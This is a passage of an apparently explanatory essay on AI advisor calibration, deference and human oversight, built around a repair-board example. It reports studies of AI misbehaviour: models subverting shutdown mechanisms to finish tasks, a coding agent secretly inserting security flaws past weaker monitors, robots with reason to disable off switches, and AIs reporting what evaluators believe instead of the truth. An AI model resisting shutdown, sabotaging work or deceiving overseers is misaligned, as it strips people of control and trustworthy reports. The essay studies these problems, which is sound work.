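where γ is the largest possible covariance between the errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance in her signal is noise, γ must be below 0.2. For a yes-or-no decision like the board's, Byun and Wilder construct a rule that overrules the person only when a cautious estimate of the probability of success falls clearly on the other side of her action threshold.

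The condition is easier to meet when the person's own signal is poor. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since her main reason to use the AI is then that her own judgment is weak. An overseer of a superhuman advisor would often be in this position. She would still need grounds other than the AI's own word for believing that its signal reaches the minimum.

Byun and Wilder also compared people's errors with those of two 2025 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is expected, since an event that surprises one careful forecaster will often surprise another. Asking the model to reason differently from people usually left the correlation positive. In the one case where it became negative, combining the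 human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Some institutions report the probability of an event separately from their confidence in the analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, defines words by ranges of probability, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood.

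The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also has two scales. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and confidence runs from very low to very high depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. Under its 2010 guidance, confidence is not a probability, and authors may leave it out when they state a probability in which they have high confidence.

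On such scales, the pump and the valve with two possible alloys would have the same likelihood of success, but confidence would be higher for the pump. But after the 100 repairs to the third alloy, an analyst might wrongly report high confidence because she had plenty of evidence, unless she also checked how well the best hypothesis fitted the results.

Readers don't always keep the two scales separate. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of experts who had written for the IPCC. The experts gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". Widening the range for weaker evidence is reasonable, but it means a likelihood term doesn't have the fixed meaning the scale gives it.

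Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, got more encouraging results by dividing confidence into specific parts. They asked separately about the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much new information might change the estimate. Each part had a distinct effect on how national security professionals judged a decision, and inexperienced forecasters could also tell the parts apart. An AI advisor could report the three parts separately, perhaps with its probability for "none of these".

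### Does a more knowledgeable advisor have fewer blind spots?

A superhuman advisor would probably overlook fewer possibilities when answering a familiar question, since it might know every alloy in use and could search the records of failures in other industries. But discoveries can also raise new questions. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer regions unknown, while discovering the structure of DNA made people think they were more ignorant than they had believed. An advisor that proposes repairs nobody has ever tried may run into possibilities that no existing list covers.

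Overseers would also be less able to notice what the advisor had missed. Suppose an ordinary advisor overlooks an important possibility in 10% of cases and the board's engineers notice half of these omissions, so 5% go undetected. A more knowledgeable advisor might overlook something in only 4% of cases, but the engineers might notice none of these omissions. The board would still be slightly better off, with omissions going undetected in 4% of cases instead of 5%. If the new advisor overlooked something in 6% of cases, the board would be worse off, even though the advisor had improved.

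A second AI advisor could point out omissions in place of the engineers, but only if it didn't have the same gaps as the first. Two systems trained on much the same material may well share gaps.

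## Handing the decision back when uncertain

So far the board has decided every proposal itself. With hundreds of repairs a year, it may prefer to let the advisor go ahead with most of them and hand back the rest. It then needs a rule for which repairs the advisor hands back. One obvious rule, that the advisor acts when it is confident and asks when it is not, can make the results worse and gives the board the least say over the most capable advisor.

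Deference means that the advisor hands the decision to the overseer. For example, it might send the board a valve proposal with its evidence and a probability of 0.55, and leave the choice to the board. Abstention means that the advisor declines to answer, whether or not anyone else takes up the question. Obedience means that the advisor follows the overseer's instruction even when it thinks the overseer is probably wrong. If the board halts a repair that the advisor rates at 0.95 and the advisor stops, it is obeying rather than deferring, because it did not choose to hand the decision back. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, for example by shutting it down, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist.

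### When is low confidence a reason to ask?

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for abstention while studying machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they could not make out. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, a right one costs nothing, and declining to answer costs *c*. An advisor that gives its best answer a probability *p* expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L* by answering, so it should answer only if

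*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If naming the wrong broken part costs 10 and declining costs 3, the advisor should answer above 0.7 and abstain below it.

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejected case, no matter who deals with it afterwards. Research on "learning to defer" replaces this price with the result the person would actually get. Let *q* be the probability that she answers this case correctly and *k* the cost of asking her. The advisor should hand the case over if

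*q* − *k*/*L* > *p*.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for when asking the human carries no penalty. The case goes to the human or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right.

If an advisor is 60% confident and a person is right half the time, then out of 100 such cases the advisor alone would get 60 right and the person would get 50. The board would also have to pay for her time. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.7 would still have handed all 100 to her. A superhuman advisor's hardest questions may well be like this, because whatever makes them hard for the advisor may make them even harder for people.

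Handing a model's least confident cases to people can already lower accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared the model GPT-5-mini with people recruited online. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model got 19.3% right, while the people's majority answers were right 12.5% of the time. On the 122 questions, drawn from several sources, where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right and unaided people got 28.4%. Handing those questions to people would have lowered the score, though experts would probably have done better than these participants.

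High confidence can be just as poor a guide. An advisor that is 90% sure should still ask a person who is right 99% of the time, if asking takes little time or effort. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical AI that confidently declares an Alzheimer's patient healthy when a clinician could have supplied further tests. They seek the policy that asks for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often the AI acts alone in cases where help would have improved its output. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would make a material difference is above a threshold, so the AI's confidence in its own answer matters only as evidence about that probability.

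An AI can learn whether help would have made a difference only by asking for it. The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues therefore also asks for help in a small random share of the cases below the threshold. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, the algorithm asked less often than the model did when left to decide for itself, and it missed useful help about as often or less often. But the algorithm relies on someone judging whether help improved the answer, so it would have nothing to learn from on questions whose answers can't be checked. In three of the four kinds of task tested, the answers could be verified.

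### Giving people the doubtful cases

Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that dividing work between an AI and people according to the AI's confidence can succeed when people are good at the cases they receive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. It searched the web and judged each sentence 50 separate times, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

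The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Handing just those sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

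Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. In a later round, after the raters had practised, their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference, but dividing the cases by confidence still helped.

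Xu, Jain and colleagues tried the approach on a wider range of tasks and found almost no benefit. The model alone scored 68.9%, and the best division of labor between the model and people scored 69.3%. The study was far too small to show whether this 0.4-point gain was real. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and its confidence was not a reliable way to identify them. On the three sets of questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

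This is a serious weakness for oversight. In one of those sets, people scored slightly higher than the model, 83.3% to 81.7%, so human judgment could have helped, but a rule based on confidence could not identify the questions that needed it. Xu and colleagues calculated that, on the 122 questions where the model was least confident, choosing the right answer whenever either the model or the people had it would have scored 53.3%, well above the score of either.

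### Who decides who decides?

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this problem is inherent in delegation. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated for some way of grouping cases. If the rule that assigns cases relies on calibrated estimates of how often the person is right, it gives the best results only if its own grouping is fine enough to pick out the cases where she is better than the model. Delegation thus shifts the work of calibration to the rule. The finer the distinctions the person can draw, the more of her expertise the rule has to contain, and it may eventually contain enough that she is no longer needed.

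If the person knows things that the rule cannot observe, even the best rule may fall short. Suppose the advisor judges 80% of repairs correctly. In a quarter of the cases, the board has heard something relevant from its crews and judges 95% correctly, while in the rest it judges 55% correctly. The advisor cannot tell these cases apart. It can only use the board's average,

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.65,

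so it never defers, and 80% of the decisions are correct. If each case went to the better judge, the figure would be 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.8, or about 84%.

The board could recover the difference by claiming cases itself, since it knows when it has heard from its crews. So it is not enough for the advisor to choose when to defer. An overseer with private knowledge also needs the power to step in uninvited, and the advisor must allow it.

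### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether an advisor that cares only about good results would let a person decide. In its simple game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is uncertain, and its only aim is to do what is best for her. The robot can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

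A version with two possible values keeps the arithmetic simple. The action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, both for good actions and for bad ones. If the robot waits, she lets a good action through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

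0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Waiting is better if *e* is below 0.4. With a probability *p* above one half in place of 0.6, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if

*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot should defer to the person only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot has a 0.95 probability of being right, she has to be wrong less than 5% of the time for it to defer.

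| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, person never errs | Value of waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 8.99 |

If the person never errs, the robot always does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot has about the action's value. They also show that the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because her decision gives it useful information and waiting loses nothing. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer, from 4 in the first row to 0.01 in the last. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is already worse than acting when the robot's confidence is 0.95. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting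 is worth half as much as acting.

"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving. This example may be uncomfortable for someone overseeing a superhuman advisor, because the advisor might rate her judgment on engineering questions not much higher than the car rates the toddler's judgment of its driving.

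Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its value fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Calibration therefore does not stop deference from fading, because a calibrated advisor that is right 99.9% of the time is also 99.9% confident and has little reason to ask.

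### Uncertainty about what people want

One possible reply is that the game covers uncertainty about values as well as facts. An advisor might know everything about valves and still not know how the board weighs a flood against a month without power. The board would seldom be wrong about that, so the advisor would have a lasting reason to defer to it.

Handing the decision back works only while the advisor is unsure what people want. One reader, commenting on a forum post about the Google DeepMind work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, argued that AI systems will become too good at predicting people for uncertainty about human behavior to guarantee corrigibility. An AI could predict what a human committee would say about a proposal and treat the prediction as feedback, so the committee would not need to meet.

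Bridgers, replying for her co-authors, asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. People would have to check them, and keep checking because values change. This gives overseers a good reason to stay involved, but it may not give the advisor a reason to involve them, because an advisor already certain of its predictions would expect to learn nothing from the meeting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision. If it could learn them another way, it might do best to disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide.

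### Certainty for the wrong reasons

Suppose a robot gives an action a 0.95 probability of being good, the person errs 10% of the time, and she orders it to stop. Her order is evidence that the action is bad. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is good falls to

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

Going ahead still has an expected value of about 3.6, so a robot guided only by expected value would take full account of her objection and then override her if it could.

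This would be the right decision if the 0.95 were right, but it could be wrong if programmers made errors in the machine's model of what people might value. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which such errors remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine learns what a person values from what she does.)

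Suppose all of an advisor's hypotheses about the board's wishes concern money and reliability, and none includes the fish in the river below the installation. If a repair would save money but poison the fish, the advisor may be certain that the repair is good. When the board orders a halt, the advisor can explain the order only as a mistake. More such orders would lower its estimate of the board's judgment but would never change its view of the repair, because it gives the true explanation a probability of zero.

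*Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this kind accepts shutdown under four conditions. Two of them are that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the system knows what she has observed. Real overseers will break the first by being cautious, and the second whenever they act on private knowledge, which is when their intervention is most useful. Carey suggests looking for guarantees that depend on less, for example on one small verified module working correctly rather than on the machine's whole model of human values.

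Soares and colleagues had already tried to make systems corrigible without relying on uncertainty. They analyzed goals meant to make a system shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the button press. The shutdown behavior also had to carry over to any new systems it built. None of the proposals met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open". According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Although such a robot has no reason to resist shutdown, it also has no reason to protect the switch.

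### Incomplete preferences and a strict priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend one part of the uncertainty approach and replace another. In their model, a robot learns a human's preferences from her choices. They prove that if she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, the robot can stay under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about her preferences, rather than just a single best guess.

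Benavoli and colleagues also identify a way people can look less reliable than they are. Suppose the board cannot say whether a cheaper repair is better or worse than one that disturbs the village less. If the advisor makes the board choose, the board may pick the cheaper repair in March and the less disruptive one in April. The advisor would take the reversal as a sign of poor judgment and become less willing to defer to the board. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers, which do not allow this reply.

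For shutdown itself, one proposal gives the instruction lexical priority over the task. The robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. No amount of task value can then make up for disobeying, whereas under ordinary expected utility a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring the instruction. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because some differences are infinitely larger than others.

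With this priority, obedience no longer depends on how sure the robot is that the person is wrong. But if every action carries some tiny risk of interfering with a future shutdown, a robot that strictly put that risk first might spend all its effort on reducing it and never repair a valve. Designers would have to define interference narrowly enough to avoid this. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that a preference that changes with the instruction is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

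### Calibrated conservatism

Another approach takes the decision to hold back away from the advisor's own confidence. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, consider an AI agent that proposes several actions and scores each one by its own preferences. One option is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring. A group of weaker overseers, which may be smaller AI models, also scores every option. Each action then receives a penalty Δ, the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

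agent's score − λΔ.

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, someone observes a loss between 0 and 1, and the system adjusts λ:

λ_new = λ_old + η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the people in charge will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one complete failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe step lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to undo the effect of one failure, which matches a target of one failure in 20.

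Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They tested the method on 300 software problems. A coding agent had secret instructions to insert a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time, and ten weaker models reviewed each solution after seeing only a few files.

| Policy | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
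|---|---|---|
| Always use the safe baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets against an agent that was trying to do harm, which no rule based on the agent's own confidence could guarantee. But at the 5% target, the system solved only slightly more problems than if it had always used the baseline.

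The guarantee depends on someone observing the losses. Overman and Bayati show that it holds under moderate noise and delay, but if the board never learns whether advice was harmful, λ can't be updated. The guarantee also requires a baseline that does no harm, and refusing to repair a dam before a flood may not qualify. They acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It limits the average rate of harm, which doesn't prevent the first failure from destroying the installation.

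### Should deference follow from calibration?

The simplest design would be to make the advisor calibrated and let its estimates determine when it defers. It would ask the board when the board is likely to decide better and otherwise act on its own, so nobody would lose value by handing decisions to a worse judge. If the advisor's probabilities were right, this design would be hard to improve on.

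The alternative is to train the advisor to hand certain decisions back even when it is sure. If the advisor reports 0.95 and the board errs 10% of the time, the advisor calculates that handing the decision over lowers the expected value from 9 to 8.5, a loss of 0.5. But if the true probability is 0.55, as it was for repairs to the third alloy, acting is worth 1 and handing over is worth 4.5, a gain of 3.5. A fixed rule to hand over would therefore raise the expected value overall if more than one in eight of the reports at 0.95 were this badly wrong. The advisor cannot discover this from its own probabilities, which show a loss of 0.5 every time. Because the rule protects against miscalibration, it is most useful to a board that cannot verify the reports.

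Handing the decision to the board provides no insurance, however, if the board has no insight into the case. If the board is wrong 50% of the time, handing over is worth only 0.5 even when the true probability is 0.55, while acting is worth 1. Making a superhuman advisor return every question that humans can't check would mostly replace its judgment with guesses.

Requiring the advisor to obey orders to stop loses much less value, because the rule applies only when the overseer steps in. If the board halts one in a hundred repairs for no good reason, and each was worth 9, it loses an average of 0.09 per proposal. In return, it can stop the advisor after a run of failures or a change in the board's own priorities, neither of which requires it to understand valves. It therefore seems better for the advisor to use calibrated probabilities to decide when to ask, but to obey an order to stop however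 sure it is. No probability it reports should exempt it from obeying, especially since an advisor may sometimes gain by misstating its confidence.

Developers do not yet know how to train such obedience reliably. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that should normally take precedence. Even if the advisor obeyed perfectly, the board would still have to know when to give the order. If the board cannot check the advice and never sees the outcome, it needs some other evidence that the advisor's confidence has become miscalibrated.

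## Testing calibration where answers cannot be checked

An auditor needs outcomes to measure an advisor's calibration. She can collect them within a year or so for pump refits, but she may never see any for the warning about an intelligence explosion. Calibration is therefore hardest to measure where overseers cannot judge the advice by its results and must rely on the report alone.

### Why an estimate needs outcomes

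When outcomes are missing, the board could ask the advisor to grade its own reports, ask it the same question fifty times and count how often the answers agree, or have a second AI review the work. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that no such method can put a useful limit on the calibration error without true answers, which machine learning researchers call labels.

The proof considers an advisor that reports 0.9 confidence for each of 1,000 repairs whose results nobody sees. If 900 of the repairs work, the calibration error is zero, and if none work, it is 0.9. The advisor's proposals, reports and reasoning are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these must give the same estimate *v* in both. That estimate is off by *v* in the first case and by 0.9 − *v* in the second, and the larger of these is at least 0.45. Asking the advisor more questions would not help,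 because its answers would also be the same in both cases.

Wang puts the bound at one half, using a hypothetical world in which the success rate exceeds the report by 1. This can't happen when the report is near certainty, because a success rate can't exceed 1, but the proof still works if the success rate falls short of the report instead. The theorem also requires the gap between report and success rate to change gradually from one report to the next, and a constant gap meets this condition.

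The proof depends much more on allowing any relation at all between the proposals and their outcomes. A critic could object that a competent reviewer would surely notice if all 1,000 repairs were hopeless. If the board knows that a second AI judges 95% of repairs correctly, both those that will work and those that will fail, it can indeed learn something. When this reviewer approves 68% of the repairs, the true success rate *r* satisfies

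0.95*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.68,

so *r* is 0.7 and the advisor's 0.9 is much too high. But someone had to compare the reviewer's judgments with outcomes to get the 95%. If the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, the same 68% implies a success rate of 0.8. The theorem leaves room for AI reviewers, but the board needs outcomes to know how far to trust them.

These outcomes also have to come from the kind of case being tested. Wang points out that a monitor fitted to one set of cases cannot detect miscalibration on a different set without labels from the new set. Access to the model's inner workings does not remove the need for labels, but it could reduce the number needed if it narrowed down the forms the miscalibration might take.

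Wang's experiments are less convincing than the proof. In tests of three language models on five benchmarks, a model's confidence usually did not predict the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. But some of the correlations behind this finding seem to have been calculated from only about three confidence levels, too few to show much either way.

### How many outcomes are enough?

Even when outcomes are available, the board may need more of them than it can collect. If a failed repair cost 3,996 instead of 6, the action threshold would be 3,996/4,000, or 0.999. The board would want evidence that repairs reported at 0.999 or higher work at least 99.9% of the time.

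If the true rate were only 99.9%, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, this probability has to be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

So the board needs about 3,000 outcomes without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement by more than half.

| Reliability claimed | Outcomes needed with no failures | Outcomes needed with one failure |
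|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A good advisor may well fail this test. If its repairs work 99.95% of the time, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure. The outcomes also have to be independent. If repairs succeed or fail together in batches of a hundred, 3,000 successes support a claimed success rate of only about 90%. And only repairs with a reported confidence of about 0.999 count. If the advisor is that confident about one proposal in ten, the board has to go through 30,000 proposals.

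Measuring calibration error is harder still, because the auditor has to estimate the advisor's success rate at many levels of confidence. In Wang's analysis, an auditor who does not choose her cases needs on the order of 1/ε² outcomes to measure calibration error to within the advisor's error rate ε, or about a million when ε is 0.001. If she can choose which confidence levels to test, she needs on the order of 1/ε, or about a thousand. On MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Wang estimates that for a model that gets 16% of answers wrong, differences in calibration smaller than about 0.028 are indistinguishable from noise. The corresponding limit for differences in accuracy is about 0.006. Better advisors need longer audits because their remaining errors are harder to find.

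### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The board might have a long record of the advisor's forecasts about repairs that succeed or fail within a year, but only one forecast about a new dam lining, which gives a probability of 0.9 that it will last fifty years. The board can reasonably rely on the record, because the same system produced all of these forecasts, perhaps by the same process. An advisor that has been calibrated on pumps, weather and elections is also more likely to be calibrated on dam linings than one that has been calibrated only on pumps.

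Questions whose answers people can't check differ systematically from those whose answers they can. When people can't check an answer, it is usually because the question is new, concerns the distant future, or involves something no instrument measures. Each of these can also make the advisor more likely to be wrong. Developers also have more correct answers to train on for checkable questions, so training corrects the advisor's mistakes mainly on those questions.

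*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fields that have a strong outside check, such as a proof assistant or a laboratory measurement, with fields where the model's own judgment is often the main signal. The paper reviews 24 AI systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. None of the systems built on language models had a demonstrably validated outside check within its research loop. The paper also cites ChemCrow, a chemistry system from 2023, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when acting as its own evaluator. A system's good record in a field where a proof assistant checks every answer is weak evidence that its work is reliable where only the model has judged it.

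### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

Track records have a deeper problem, which AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how developers could train an AI to report what it knows when people cannot see the facts. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, people watch a diamond through a camera. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI may know which has happened, but people see the same picture either way.

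The developers train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, and reward the answers they judge to be correct. The AI might become a "direct translator", which reports what it knows, or a "human simulator", which predicts what people would conclude from the camera and reports that. Whenever people judge correctly, both give the same answer and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and then the simulator's answer earns the reward.

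The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose the board counts a valve repair as a success if a pressure gauge reads normal afterwards. The gauge reads normal after 95% of repairs, but in 5% of all repairs it is stuck at normal while the valve leaks, so only 90% of repairs work. An advisor that predicts the gauge reading will report 0.95 and look perfectly calibrated in the board's records, while one that predicts whether the repair worked will report 0.9 and look underconfident.

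If the board's checks were perfect, the record would favor neither. By Bayes' rule,

P(translator | record) / P(simulator | record) = [P(translator) / P(simulator)] × [P(record | translator) / P(record | simulator)].

When both would have given the same reports on every question the board has checked, the last ratio is 1. A board that began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after 3,000 correct answers. The record does rule out advisors that are careless or ignorant of the subject, but the board cannot use it to determine whether the advisor will report the truth about a valve that no gauge can reach.

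Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use diagrams of training to show which facts influence others and which can affect the AI's reward. In one example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend on it. They can reward correct answers about temperature and hope that the AI will be just as honest about the sun.

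Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about the AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. Such a method cannot favor an honest system over an equally capable one that predicts its evaluators' judgments, so it may produce either. They say the result also covers systems that only answer questions, including Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI".

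The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that training will usually produce a simulator. A direct translator might be easier to learn than a simulator because it doesn't need a model of its human judges. But the translation itself may be complicated. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. An AI that understands valves through concepts no engineer has would have to work out which of those concepts corresponds to "the repair worked".

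### Waiting for the outcome

Some uncheckable questions become checkable later. In the 1840s, astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, too faint to see with the naked eye. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune's existence as an example of a fact that was hidden until someone had the right instrument.

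Researchers now test AI forecasters by scoring their predictions once the outcomes are known. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 1,587 questions that a public benchmark released between May and July 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could search only news articles published before each question appeared, so it could not have looked up the answers if the date filter worked. Its Brier score was about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

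Checking long-term forecasts against later events catches an advisor that merely repeats what people believe today, because events will sometimes prove those people wrong. But it misses an advisor that predicts what people will eventually conclude, even if a stuck gauge has misled them. The delay is also a problem, because the developers will probably have replaced the advisor several times by the time a ten-year forecast comes due.

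The board can get some warning of poor calibration in long-range forecasts by grouping resolved forecasts by time horizon. If the calibration error is 0.02 at one month, 0.05 at six months and 0.1 at two years, the board has no reason to take a ten-year forecast at face value. If the error stays flat, the board has modest support for relying on forecasts with somewhat longer horizons.

The board needs a different approach for refused repairs, since waiting will not reveal whether they would have worked. It could approve a random one in twenty of them. In the original example, each such approval loses 4 on average and the board would refuse half of all proposals, so the experiment reduces the average gain per proposal from 1 to 0.9. That loss is reasonable for checking reports of 0.2, but the board could not do the same with repairs that might destroy the installation.

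### Questions whose answers someone else knows

The board could also test the advisor on questions that a third party can answer but the board cannot. For example, a laboratory might cut open 100 old valves that all look sound from the outside and find that 40 are cracked. The board gives the advisor the inspection data from before the cutting and asks for the probability that each valve is sound. An advisor that simulates the board would report a high probability for every valve. If the advisor gives low probabilities to most of the cracked valves, it must be using something the board does not know.

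This test gives better evidence than a record on questions the board can answer, because the translator and the simulator of the board now give different reports. But an advisor that predicts what the laboratory would find also passes. On a question the laboratory cannot settle either, that advisor might report the laboratory's mistaken conclusion. Using a better-informed third party rules out more simulators, but not a simulator of the best-informed judge available. The test also works only if the advisor treats the test questions like any others, and a capable advisor may be able to guess that someone already knows the condition of an old valve.

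*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under evaluators that range from poorly informed to well informed, and telling it which kind it is answering. When developers use the model, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it will extend the trend beyond the best evaluator it met in training. Nobody has the answers needed to check whether it has done so.

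### Contradictions between answers

An overseer who cannot tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that two answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Anyone can check this without knowing how good the team is. If the model breaks the rule, at least one of its probabilities is wrong, but the check does not show which.

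Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in a few dozen they differed by more than 0.75. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A beginner can therefore catch a superhuman system in a serious mistake, though finding one may take a long search.

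The size of a contradiction between forecasts can be measured by the profit it guarantees to someone betting against them. If an advisor gives a repair a 0.6 chance of working and a 0.6 chance of failing, it should be willing to pay 0.6 for a bet on each outcome, where a winning bet pays 1. Someone could sell it both bets for 1.2 and pay out only 1, whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to put ten different checks on a common scale.

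These contradictions can also reveal miscalibration when no outcomes are known. Exactly one of "works" and "fails" will come true, so if the advisor reports 0.6 for both in every case, half of these predictions will come true and its calibration error is 0.1. Wang's proof does not cover this case because it assumed that perfect calibration was possible, and here logic rules it out. But passing the check puts no useful upper limit on the calibration error. Reports of 0.9 for "works" and 0.1 for "fails" are coherent whether the repairs work 90% of the time or never.

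The advisor that had never heard of the third alloy would pass many consistency checks. It reports a 0.9 chance that the next repair will work, 0.1 that it will fail and 0.81 that the next two will both work. These numbers fit together, but the true probabilities are 0.55, 0.45 and about 0.3.

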